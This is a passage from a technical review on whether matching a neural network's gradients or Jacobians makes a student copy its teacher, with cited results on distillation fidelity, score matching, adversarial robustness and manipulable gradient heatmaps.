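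The teacher can supply targets for any input, including unlabelled, noisy or adversarial ones. The student learns little about how the teacher behaves on other inputs if it sees only the training images. For robustness, Lee and colleagues' results suggest using pairs of points along the adversarial perturbation.

The teacher and student can have different hidden layers, but different input sizes or classes require adjustments. If the input sizes differ, one can resize each image for the teacher with a linear map A. By the chain rule, the teacher's gradient with respect to the original image is then Aᵀ times its gradient with respect to the resized one. Cropping gives zero gradients outside the crop, so Chan and colleagues also cropped the student's gradients to keep the discriminator from relying on the zeros. If the classes differ, the teacher needs a new last layer, or the student can match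 intermediate features instead. If the two architectures are identical, one can copy the weights instead.

### How closely students reproduce their teachers

A more accurate student doesn't necessarily match its teacher more closely. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguish a student's accuracy on new data from its fidelity, which is how closely its predictions match the teacher's. They measure fidelity by how often the two networks choose the same class and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their probabilities, which is zero only if the probabilities are identical.

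A student's agreement with its teacher needs a baseline because accurate networks agree on many images anyway. Two unrelated networks with accuracies of 75% and 95% must agree on at least 70% of images. Stanton and colleagues also train a second student from an independent teacher. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the first student's agreement comes from general accuracy rather than copying.

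Stanton and colleagues found that distillation produced a close copy in an easy case. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 MNIST digits, and the student had the same architecture. With enough extra images of handwritten characters, the two agreed on more than 99% of test images. When the teacher was a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, a student with the same architecture came nowhere near 99% agreement, even with added synthetic images. The student's size can't explain the failure, since the teacher's own weights would have given a perfect copy. The researchers found similar results with other architectures, on ImageNet and on film reviews.

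*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* identifies difficulties in optimisation as a key reason students fail to match their teachers, even on the images used for distillation. The choice of images also mattered, but the most accurate students and the most faithful ones came from different kinds of added data. When a ResNet-56 student learned from a single teacher, more synthetic images increased its fidelity (how closely it matched the teacher) but reduced its accuracy, because it had already been more accurate than the teacher. With an ensemble of three networks as the teacher, fidelity and accuracy rose together, though a large gap in fidelity remained.

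Later studies also find that students copy their teachers imperfectly, but they differ on how much this matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that when student and teacher shared an architecture, the gains from distillation on small datasets rose with fidelity, though fidelity never reached 100%. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between student-teacher agreement and performance on reasoning tasks. On two sets of arithmetic problems, the correlation was negative.

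These studies compare the predictions of student and teacher, but their gradients can differ more. Even the best student in Lee and colleagues' table, which was trained partly to match its teacher's gradients, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.643 with them.

### Smoothing the teacher first

Another approach is to make the teacher easier to copy. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) distil neural networks into short, readable mathematical formulas. Their student is a search program that combines and mutates formulas to fit the teacher's outputs. Such formulas are usually too simple to follow a network whose output changes sharply, so Dhar and colleagues train the teachers with a penalty on either the squared Jacobian norm or the spectral norms of the layers.

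Across 20 datasets with 50 trials each, the Jacobian penalty raised the formulas' R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains, by 0.053 on average, and the spectral penalty raised it by 0.036. The formulas improved on every dataset, but three datasets account for more than half of the total gain from the Jacobian penalty, and the median gain was only about 0.03. Penalising the Jacobian at the data points may have worked better than the spectral penalty because it lets the teacher change sharply elsewhere, but it takes more computation.

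Smoothing can make the teacher much less accurate. On California house prices, a Jacobian penalty with a weight of 0.3 cut the teacher's average Jacobian norm from 34.9 to 0.39, but its R² fell from 0.77 to 0.56. That was still better than the 0.43 of a formula fitted directly to the data. The best penalty weight varied between datasets, so Dhar and colleagues had to search for it for each one. The resulting formula also approximates the smoothed teacher, which may behave quite differently from the network someone wanted to understand.

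## When matching derivatives implies matching outputs

Suppose a student network's derivatives match its teacher's. Whether their outputs also match depends on where the derivatives match and whether they match in full or only in size. Matching at every input is the strongest case, and matching in size alone is the weakest.

### Equal Jacobians everywhere

Let S be the student, T the teacher and D = S − T the difference between their outputs. Suppose the Jacobians of S and T are equal throughout a connected region, one in which a path inside the region joins any two points.

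1. Along any such path x(t), the chain rule gives the derivative of D(x(t)) as (J_S − J_T)·x′(t), which is zero.
2. D therefore has the same value at both ends of every path, so it is constant on the region.

The conclusion also holds for ReLU networks, because one can shift a path slightly so that it crosses the boundaries between linear pieces only at isolated points, where the outputs are continuous.

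The constant has one entry per logit, and it can change the predicted label. In the small two-class model from the first section, adding 2 to the second logit leaves the Jacobian unchanged at every input, but the logits at x become 1.5 and 2.5, so the model now picks class 2. The teacher's output at one input is enough to find the constant.

With two classes, the gradients of the log-probabilities contain this information already. If the first class has probability p, then

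p·∇log p + (1 − p)·∇log(1 − p) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The two gradients point in opposite directions and the ratio of their lengths is (1 − p)/p, which gives p wherever they aren't zero.

If the Jacobians are only nearly equal, their differences can add up along the path. When the spectral norm of J_S − J_T is at most 0.01 everywhere on a path of length 10, the output difference D changes by at most 0.1 from one end to the other.

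### A match at chosen points

In practice, training compares derivatives only at a finite number of inputs. Take a single output, such as the difference between two class scores, and suppose the student matches both its value and its gradient at x. If the curvature of the two functions is at most K_S and K_T, the gap between them at a distance r from x is at most

½(K_S + K_T)r²

The gap starts at zero with zero slope. Its slope can grow by at most K_S + K_T per unit of distance, because one function may bend upwards while the other bends downwards. Integrating the slope over the distance gives the bound, much as in the curvature certificates for a single model.

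If the teacher and student each have a curvature bound of 1 and r = 0.5, their outputs differ by at most 0.25. The functions ½x² and −½x² match in value and gradient at zero and differ by exactly 0.25 at 0.5, so no smaller bound is possible without further assumptions. If the output is the difference between two class scores, the student gives the teacher's label wherever the teacher's difference is larger than 0.25. If the match at x is imperfect, a value error of a and a gradient error of b add a + br to the bound.

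The curvature bounds must hold all the way from x to the new input, and a ReLU network has no finite bound if its slope jumps on the way. This is why the small model and its copy without the ReLU can match exactly at x but disagree at (1.2, −0.5).

The bound is useful only near a matched point, and covering a whole space with such points quickly becomes impossible. If the inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1, and each must lie within 0.5 of a matched point, the balls of radius 0.5 around the matched points need a total volume of at least 1.

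| Input coordinates | Volume of one ball | Minimum number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.79 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 402 |
| 20 | 0.000000025 | about 41 million |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | below 10⁻⁸⁸⁹ | more than 10⁸⁸⁹ |

Halving r reduces the largest possible gap from 0.25 to about 0.06, but multiplies these minimums by 2ⁿ for n coordinates. Real images occupy only a small part of the cube. If they lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, the number of points needed depends mainly on that surface's dimension. That helps with ordinary images, but an adversary can perturb an image off the surface.

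### Recovering a network from its gradients

These numbers depend on no assumptions about the two functions beyond their curvature. If the form of the teacher is known, far fewer points are enough, and a linear function needs only one.

Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extend this to networks with one hidden layer of h ReLUs and a single output:

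f(x) = w₁·max(A₁·x, 0) + … + w_h·max(A_h·x, 0)

where Aᵢ is the weight vector of hidden unit i and wᵢ is its output weight. Their algorithm finds a network that computes exactly the same function, as follows.

1. Choose a random line through the input space. The gradient is constant within each linear piece of the network, so it changes along the line only where a unit switches on or off.
2. Use binary search to find two nearby points on the line with different gradients. If only one unit switches between them, the difference between the gradients is wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ.
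3. Repeat until every unit has been found.
4. Work out on which side of its boundary each unit is active, by solving linear equations that use the network's outputs at h chosen inputs and their negatives.

For example, let f(x) = 2·max(x₁, 0) − 3·max(x₂, 0). The gradient is (2, 0) at (1, −0.1) and (2, −3) at (1, 0.1). The difference, (0, −3), gives the second unit's weights, but −3·max(−x₂, 0) would produce the same difference. Step 4 determines which of the two units is correct.

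The number of queries grows in proportion to h·log h and doesn't depend on the number of input coordinates. With outputs alone, the number must grow at least in proportion to h times the number of coordinates. The theorem assumes that the weight vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden units than inputs. It also requires exact answers at inputs the algorithm chooses, and a network with no biases, the constants that most networks add inside each unit. Without biases, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x, so the gradients determine the outputs with no unknown constant.

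Milli and colleagues also tried deeper networks, for which they have no theorem. They trained a new classifier to match the original's outputs and gradients at randomly chosen images. For a convolutional network on MNIST, the copy reached 95% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, while a copy trained on outputs alone needed 1,000 queries. For two larger networks on CIFAR-10, VGG11 and ResNet-18, using gradients cut the number of queries by a factor of ten. Gradients helped very little when a ResNet-18 was trained to copy a VGG11.

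These experiments measured the copies' accuracy on the true labels, not how closely their outputs matched the original's, so they don't show that the copies computed the same function.

### A match on average over the data

Jacobian matching minimises the average mismatch over a dataset, so a bound that starts from an average would be more useful. The Poincaré inequality provides one. It says that the variance of a function over a distribution is at most a constant times the average squared length of its gradient:

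Var(d(X)) ≤ C·E‖∇d(X)‖²

Here X is a random input and E is the average over inputs. The Poincaré constant C is the smallest number for which the inequality holds for every function d whose values and first derivatives have finite average squares.

Let d be the difference between a student's output and its teacher's. If the average squared gradient mismatch is 0.01 and C is 1, the variance of d is at most 0.01, so d typically stays within about 0.1 of its average. The inequality doesn't limit that average, so one still has to match the average output.

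C depends only on the distribution of inputs. *Statistical Estimation of the Poincaré constant and Application to Sampling Multimodal Distributions* (Pillaud-Vivien, Bach and colleagues, 2019) gives a value of 1 for a standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions. For other normal distributions, C is the largest variance in any direction. Doubling all distances between inputs multiplies C by four.

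C is also the typical time for which a particle's starting point affects where it is likely to be, if the particle drifts towards regions with more data while random kicks push it around. If the data form two dense groups with little in between, the particle rarely crosses from one to the other, so C is large. In one dimension, C grows exponentially with the depth of the dip between the groups in the log of the data's density.

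### Two separated clusters

With two completely separate clusters, C is infinite. Suppose model A's log-odds, the difference between its two class scores, are −3 throughout the first cluster and +3 throughout the second, while model B's are −3 throughout both. Both models' log-odds are constant within each cluster, so their gradients, Hessians and all higher derivatives are zero there and match. But in the second cluster, A gives the second class a probability of 95% and B gives it 5%, so they predict different classes for every input in that cluster.

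If the clusters are equally common, the difference between the models is 0 on half the data and 6 on the other half, so its variance is 9. The average squared gradient mismatch is zero, and no finite C satisfies 9 ≤ C × 0. Matching more derivatives wouldn't help, but comparing the outputs at one input from each cluster would reveal the disagreement.

Johnson (2018), in *Convergence of the Poincaré constant*, gives a similar example with two points and notes that the argument works for any discrete distribution. A training set is a finite list of points, so its Poincaré constant is also infinite. Using the inequality requires a small gradient mismatch over the distribution the data came from, which a perfect match on the training set doesn't guarantee.

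The problem remains even when a few inputs fall between the clusters. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and come equally often from two normal clusters with standard deviation 1, centred at −5 and 5. Suppose also that A's log-odds are 3·tanh(5x), which rises from −3 to 3 around zero, and B's are −3 everywhere. The average squared difference between their gradients is only about 0.0001, because inputs almost never fall where A's output changes. The variance of the difference between their outputs is still about 9, so C must be at least 85,000. If the centres are at −1 and 1 instead, a theorem of Johnson's shows that C is at most 15.8.

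An average can also hide a disagreement on a rare cluster. If the second cluster contains 1% of the data, the difference of 6 there contributes only 0.36 to the variance. *Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities for mixtures* (Schlichting, 2018) shows that C can stay bounded as one component of a mixture becomes rarer, while a related quantity, the log-Sobolev constant, may grow without limit.

### The same problem in generative models

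Generative models trained by score matching have the same weakness. Score matching fits the gradient of the log of the data's density. If the data form one connected region, this gradient determines the density, because total probability must be 1. If the data form two separate regions, each has its own unknown constant, so a model can match every gradient and still give the regions the wrong shares of the total probability. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) describes score matching as "completely blind" to these shares. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) calls the problem mode blindness.

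Koehler, Heckett and Risteski (2022), in *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching*, prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model to the data is at most the model's log-Sobolev constant times the average squared gradient mismatch. A small mismatch therefore implies similar distributions when this constant is not too large. The constant is at least half the Poincaré constant, so it is also very large for well-separated clusters. It depends on the trained model, which one can examine, and not on the unknown data distribution.

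Adding noise can restore the missing information. For the earlier clusters centred at −5 and 5, the average squared difference between the gradients of the log-densities with equal shares and with an 80/20 split is about 0.000006. Shrinking every input towards zero moves the centres closer together, and adding enough noise keeps each cluster's standard deviation at 1. When the centres reach −1 and 1, the clusters overlap and the average squared difference is about 0.15.

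Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, learn these gradients at many noise levels. Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, use this to explain why such models can get the shares right. They prove that, under mild conditions, a small total mismatch across the noise levels implies a small error in the shares for mixtures of two normal distributions. A poor choice of noise levels can make the model exaggerate one cluster.

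They also prove a more general result for mixtures of any two distributions. Under its assumptions, seeing only noisy measurements of the original gradients makes the worst-case squared error in the shares at least twice as large as seeing them at a suitable noise level. This guaranteed factor of two is much smaller than the change in the example above.

Adding noise to the inputs can help distillation for a related reason if the noise is large enough to move them between the clusters, but matching the teacher's outputs on both clusters is simpler.

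### Matching only the sizes

Many comparisons of sensitivity report only the norm of the gradient, but even equal norms at every input are little evidence that two models' outputs match. For example, a linear classifier with weights (1, 0) assigns the positive class when x₁ > 0, and one with weights (0, 1) does so when x₂ > 0. Both have a gradient of length 1 at every input, yet they disagree whenever x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs, which covers half of all directions from the origin. Classifiers with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) also have equal gradient norms, and they disagree everywhere except on the boundary.

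Two linear classifiers whose boundaries pass through the origin disagree on a share of input directions equal to the angle between their weight vectors, which are also their gradients, divided by 180 degrees. A cosine of 0.9 between the gradients gives 14% disagreement, and a cosine of 0.64 gives 28%. In deep networks the gradient changes from input to input, so these percentages illustrate the effect of gradient direction but don't predict how often two trained networks will disagree.

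Matching only the directions, by contrast, can preserve the labels but change the probabilities. Weights of (1, 0) and (10, 0) always give the same label, but at x₁ = 0.3 the first gives the positive class a probability of 57% and the second gives it 95%.

### Equal outputs with different derivatives

Matching outputs at the data points doesn't imply matching derivatives there either. The functions 0 and sin(πx) agree at every whole number, but at those points the first has slope 0 and the second has slope π or −π. Srinivas and Fleuret use this to motivate Jacobian matching, since many student networks fit the teacher's outputs at a limited number of points and the slopes help to choose between them.

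Two functions that are equal throughout a region have equal derivatives there, but functions that are only nearly equal can have very different derivatives, as with x and x + 0.1·sin(50x) in the previous section. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add a similar wave to a loss. A wave of height 0.001 and frequency 10,000 can change each entry of the loss gradient by up to 10.

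Such a wave needs very high curvature. If two functions differ by at most ε everywhere and the curvature of their difference is at most K, their gradients differ by at most √(2εK). With ε = 0.001 and K = 2, this bound is about 0.06. So for functions with limited curvature, close outputs imply close gradients, provided the outputs are close everywhere and not just at the data points.

Two classifiers can also make the same predictions with different logit Jacobians, whatever their curvature. As in the earlier example with 10x₁, adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each softmax fraction by e^g(x), which cancels. But it adds ∇g(x) to each row of the logit Jacobian, and at a given input ∇g(x) can be any vector.

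*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this effect on a VGG19 trained on ImageNet. Attribution methods produce heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, often from gradients. After a change to the network that left its probabilities intact, heatmaps based on the logits tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heatmaps based on the probabilities didn't change.

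Trained networks with similar accuracy can also have very different logit gradients even when nobody has altered them after training. On CIFAR-100, Srinivas and Fleuret trained one network with a gradient penalty, which reached 76.60% accuracy, and another with a term that pushed its logits away from a good model of the image density, which reached 74.87%. They then created images by following each network's logit gradients uphill from random inputs. A separate classifier recognised the intended class in 80% of the first network's images and 16% of the second's. The two networks don't make identical predictions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the part of the gradient that cancels out in the softmax.

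A fair comparison of two logit Jacobians has to remove that part first, which can be done by subtracting each Jacobian's average row from all of its rows. In the small model, this changes the rows (2, 1) and (−1, −3) to (1.5, 2) and (−1.5, −2). Adding 10x₁ to both logits changes the original rows to (12, 1) and (9, −3) but leaves the centred rows the same.

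## Whether classifiers with similar sensitivity behave alike

The counterexamples in the previous section prove that two classifiers can have matching derivatives and still behave differently. But most of them are functions constructed to show this, and trained networks with matching derivatives may behave more alike. Testing this requires choosing which part of the sensitivity profile to match and which behaviour to compare.

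Most published comparisons use averages, such as the mean gradient norm over a set of test images, which reveal little about individual images. Comparing the gradients' directions, or the full Jacobians, image by image is a stricter test.

Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two networks behave alike, because they can make their mistakes on different images. Similar robust accuracy is also weak evidence, because attacks may succeed on different images for each network. Agreement on individual images is stronger evidence, especially if the networks also agree on unusual inputs.

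If robust networks have similar gradients, the similarity may be a by-product of whatever made them robust. Training a network to have a particular gradient property is a better test of whether that property causes robustness, though the training may change other properties too.

### Gradient size

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the average L1 norm of the loss gradient for publicly available networks on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. Swin-B and Swin-L are two sizes of Swin Transformer. The last column gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 for the adversarially trained version of each network.

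| Network | Gradient norm, ordinary training | Gradient norm, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3,013 | 56.8 | 34.96% |
| Swin-B | 3,892 | 37.4 | 56.16% |
| Swin-L | 2,408 | 33.7 | 59.56% |

The ordinary networks all had 0% robust accuracy. Among the adversarially trained ones, those with smaller gradient norms had higher robust accuracy, but there were only three and they also differed in architecture and size, so this doesn't establish that the norm is the reason.

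Gradient size also varies within a single network. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, the gradient norm averaged 11.0 on images where a 10-step PGD attack failed and 75.9 where it succeeded. However, the network had already misclassified about 57% of the images counted as successes before the attack, given its accuracy of 76.86% on clean images and 59.25% under attack. Cross-entropy gradients tend to be larger when the network is wrong, which probably explains part of the difference.

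A tiny gradient can make an image look robust when it isn't. PGD failed on 0.25% of the ordinary ResNet-50's images, where the gradient norm averaged 0.030, far below that of any adversarially trained network. AutoAttack reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 0%, so those images weren't robust either.

### Similar curvature profiles

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the best-known example of two training methods producing similar sensitivity. They compared two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained with CURE, their curvature penalty, and the other fine-tuned on adversarial examples. They describe the curvature profiles of the two networks as very similar. A network's curvature profile is the sorted list of the 3,072 eigenvalues of its input Hessian, averaged over test images. Plots of the loss around an image also looked alike.

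Both networks were much more robust than the original, but the published tables don't compare their accuracy at the same limit. The fine-tuned network's results are for 4/255, while the table that compares CURE with adversarial training uses 8/255. That table also uses a different adversarially trained network, which was trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues and isn't in the profile comparison.

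CURE penalised curvature directly during training, so the experiment offers more than correlational evidence. Over 20 epochs, curvature fell and robust accuracy rose. But CURE also shrinks gradients, so the result doesn't isolate curvature as the cause. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training might come from higher-order effects that a Hessian can't describe, or from poorly chosen settings.

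A curvature profile also leaves out the directions in which the loss bends. A diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0 has the same eigenvalues as one with entries 0 and 4, but the loss bends only along x₁ in the first case and only along x₂ in the second. Two networks with identical profiles could therefore be vulnerable to different perturbations.

### Equal averages at the images, different behaviour nearby

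Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because they measured their ImageNet network, trained with a gradient penalty, alongside an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. The gradient and Hessian figures are averages over 3,200 validation images. The linearity error is the average squared difference between the loss and a straight-line estimate of it, at random points within 4/255 of an image.

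| Measure | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.19% | 77.78% | 77.20% |
| AutoAttack accuracy | 0.00% | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| L2 norm of the loss gradient | 28.7 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Spectral norm of the input Hessian | about 10⁶ | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Normalised curvature | about 10⁴ | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Linearity error | 0.0036 | 0.000019 | 0.000008 |

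The two robust networks have almost the same average gradient and curvature at the images themselves. These measures correctly distinguish both networks from the ordinary one, but they don't predict the 4.5-point gap between the two. The linearity error, which depends on the loss in a neighbourhood around each image, is more than twice as large for the network trained with the gradient penalty.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the loss along the line from each image to a version altered by five steps of PGD. The adversarially trained network had the higher loss very close to the image but the lower loss further out. The two networks' gradient norms started at similar values, but the norm grew faster in the network trained with the gradient penalty, and that network's curvature rose sharply a short way from the image. One explanation they offer is that the penalty makes the network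 overfit to clean images, so it looks as smooth as the adversarially trained one when measured there.

When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also penalised gradients at nearby points, by fine-tuning the network with random noise on the images, robust accuracy rose only from 51.66% to 52.04%. A random perturbation rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, so the noise may have missed the points where the two networks differ most.

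The two networks also differed in how much the gradient norm varied between images. Its standard deviation was 0.67 with the gradient penalty and 0.44 with adversarial training, although the means were equal. The networks differed most clearly on misclassified images, where the adversarially trained network nearly always had large gradients, while many of the other network's gradients were small. For this comparison, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used the version with the heavier penalty.

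When a network confidently picks the wrong class, its loss gradient is approximately the gradient of the wrong class's logit minus that of the correct class's logit. If this gradient is small, a small change to the image hardly affects the gap between the two logits. The network trained with the penalty may therefore keep some of its mistakes under changes that would correct the adversarially trained network.

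The adversarially trained network also had more gradient entries close to zero than the other network, almost all of them in the green channel. To test whether this contributed to its robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues doubled the weight of the green channel in the gradient penalty. Robust accuracy fell slightly, from 51.66% to 51.38%, so this experiment gives no evidence that small green gradients cause robustness.

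Gradient direction tracked robustness closely when Lee and colleagues trained the six students described earlier to copy a robust teacher. Ranking the students by the cosine between their gradients and the teacher's gives the same order as ranking them by AutoAttack accuracy, while ranking them by clean accuracy gives a different order. This is still a correlation across six related networks, and the methods that improved the cosine could also have improved robustness in another way.

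### Gradients that follow the edges of an image

The input gradient of an ordinary network usually looks like noise when plotted as an image. The gradients of robust networks often show the outline of the object, and researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients.

Perceptually aligned gradients aren't specific to adversarial training. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found them in networks made robust by randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. They changed an image's pixels to raise the score of a chosen class. This generally produces a grainy version of the original image with an ordinary network, but with a robust one the result resembles the chosen class. The finding supports the view that robustness tends to produce such gradients, but doesn't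 establish that such gradients produce robustness.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, tested the reverse direction by training networks so that their class gradients aligned with images representing each class. According to Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, this improved robustness on small datasets but only slightly on the larger TinyImageNet.

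Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then tried a simpler target, the edges of the input image. They calculated edge strength at each pixel by adding the squares of the horizontal and vertical rates of change.

1. Draw a class at random, favouring those to which the network gives a high probability.
2. Compute the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the image.
3. Add a penalty that falls as the cosine similarity between this gradient and the edge map rises.

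The penalty depends only on the gradient's direction, not its length. The results are for ImageNet. Each pixel's value in the saliency map is the largest absolute class gradient across the colour channels, and both correlations are computed on logarithms.

| Training | AutoAttack accuracy | Edge correlation, saliency map | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
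| Edge alignment | 35.02% | +0.61 | +0.39 |
| Gradient penalty | 51.58% | +0.56 | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 56.16% | +0.56 | +0.57 |

(This table in the paper gives 56.16% for adversarial training, against 56.12% in its main results.)

The rise from 0% to 35.02% is good evidence that training for edge alignment can cause robustness, and clean accuracy was still 76.80%. But edge alignment probably doesn't work through gradient direction alone. A network with gradients as large as the ordinary network's would be unlikely to resist attacks at 4/255, so training probably also made the gradients smaller relative to the margins.

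Saliency correlation is also a poor measure of robustness. The edge-aligned network had the highest correlation of the four, but its robust accuracy was 21 points lower than that of the adversarially trained network. The networks trained with the gradient penalty and with adversarial training had the same correlation but different robust accuracies.

Part of the explanation may be that the edge map is the same whichever class the method samples. If every logit's gradient points along the same map, the gradients share a large common part. This part has no effect on the predicted probabilities (see the previous section), so the network can partly satisfy the penalty without changing its behaviour. The common part also cancels out of the loss gradient, and the edge-aligned network has a weaker correlation than the two more robust networks when measured with that gradient.

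Other versions of the method failed. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried to align the loss gradient with the edges, the cosine similarity was still zero after 27 epochs. They did align the saliency map with the edges, but the network wasn't robust. A saliency map uses the gradients' absolute values, which hide their signs, and the network had learned gradients with the right sizes in the right places but with signs that switched rapidly from pixel to pixel.

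### Image-like gradients without robustness

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained networks, called JARNs, so that their loss gradients looked like natural images. A small adaptor network mapped the gradient into the range of pixel values, and a discriminator learned to distinguish the result from a real training image. The classifier learned to label images correctly and to fool the discriminator. Training also used images with random noise added, but no adversarial examples.

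The argument for this method relies on a theorem by Etmann and colleagues. Let g be the gradient of the margin at x. The first-order distance to a change of label is the margin divided by ‖g‖, and the alignment between gradient and image is |x·g|/‖g‖. The theorem gives

first-order distance ≤ alignment + C/‖g‖

where C is a positive constant. The alignment is largest when g points along x, so making the gradient resemble the image raises the upper limit on robustness. But it doesn't guarantee any robustness below that limit. If x has length 10, g points along it with length 1 and the margin is 0.01, the alignment is 10 but the first-order distance is only 0.01.

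These are the reported results on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 94.0% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 95.7% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |

The JARN's accuracy fell by almost half each time the number of attack steps doubled. At that rate, it would have been about 4% after 100 steps. Croce and Hein retrained the network and measured 2.06% accuracy after 100 steps of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, and 0.26% after the full AutoAttack.

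Chan and colleagues checked for gradient masking by attacking the JARN with adversarial examples made for an adversarially trained network. The JARN classified 76.7% of these correctly, so they were much weaker than attacks using its own gradients. Chan and colleagues concluded that the JARN's robustness didn't rely on masking.

Chan and colleagues were right that the gradients were useful to an attacker, as the success of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy confirms. But they mistook this for evidence that the measured robustness was real, when the 20-step attack had stopped too early. They also combined JARN with single-step adversarial training and reported 46.7% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. The AutoAttack retest covered only the plain JARN in the table, so it doesn't show whether that figure would hold.

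This result and the edge-alignment result are compatible, because the methods use different targets, datasets and architectures, and a gradient can resemble an image in many ways. The adversarially trained network and the JARN both had image-like gradients, but Chan and colleagues noticed that the JARN's covered more of the picture, while the adversarially trained network's were concentrated in small regions around the object. Together, the two experiments suggest that training for image-like gradients can produce robustness, but not reliably.

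### Similar accuracy, different explanations

Networks can behave similarly but have different gradients, so gradient-based heatmaps are not a reliable way to compare them. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* that someone can change a network's heatmaps while nearly preserving its accuracy.

"Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation" fine-tuned three trained ImageNet networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, with the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the heatmaps that show which parts of an image influence a prediction. One version of the penalty moved the highlighted area to the border of every image. Another swapped the heatmaps for two classes, so that the explanation for an elephant highlighted a fire engine in the same picture. The heatmaps changed in the same way on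 the validation images, while top-1 accuracy fell by about two percentage points and top-5 accuracy by about one.

The experiment does not show how often each altered network agreed with its original. If accuracy falls from 72% to 70%, the two versions may disagree on as few as 2% of images or as many as 58%. The heatmaps also differ from input gradients. Heo and colleagues trained the networks to change heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and Grad-CAM, which use a network's internal layers. They used plain gradient maps only to check whether the manipulation transferred, and computed these at a late layer rather than at the pixels. Maps that use internal layers can depend on how a network computes its outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.

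A simple example shows how input gradients can be manipulated. Suppose every real input has x₂ = 0. Model A has the margin 3x₁, and model B has the margin 3x₁ + 40x₂. They give identical outputs on all real inputs, but A's gradient is (3, 0) and B's is (3, 40), so a heatmap for B would highlight x₂. That heatmap would be accurate, because B does respond to changes in x₂. At (1, 0), an attacker must move the input by 1 to change A's label but by only 0.075 to change B's. Two models with identical predictions on real data can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

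Inferring behaviour from a heatmap is just as risky. Heo and colleagues trained an income classifier whose heatmap assigned high importance to race and sex, then fine-tuned it so that the heatmap no longer did, with essentially no change in accuracy. A regulator who saw only the second heatmap might conclude that the classifier ignored these features. A more direct test would be to change a person's recorded race or sex and observe the output.

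Training choices made with no intent to deceive can also change a network's sensitivity. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) trained image classifiers with larger learning rates, which make larger updates to the weights at each step. The classifiers' gradient heatmaps changed less when an adversary perturbed the input, and their accuracy remained competitive.

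Their explanation is that large steps favour weights around which the training loss is fairly flat, and that this flatness carries over to the input. They prove a version of this claim under the strong assumptions that training is close to convergence, the loss is smooth, and a quantity relating the sizes of each layer's inputs, weights and gradients doesn't fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that the benefit often didn't extend to heatmaps based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weights different parts of its input. For standard attention, larger learning rates could make these heatmaps less stable.

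A classifier can have stable gradients without having stable labels. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so no perturbation can change its gradient heatmap, but a tiny perturbation may still change its label if the input is close to the decision boundary.

### Whether an attack on one network works on another

Gradient similarity has a more direct connection to behaviour when an attacker makes an adversarial example using one network and tries it on another. Let g_A and g_B be the two networks' loss gradients at the same image. A small L2 step of size ε along g_A raises B's loss by approximately

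ε · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the gradients. The strongest small step against B would raise its loss by ε‖g_B‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of the attack's first-order strength that transfers.

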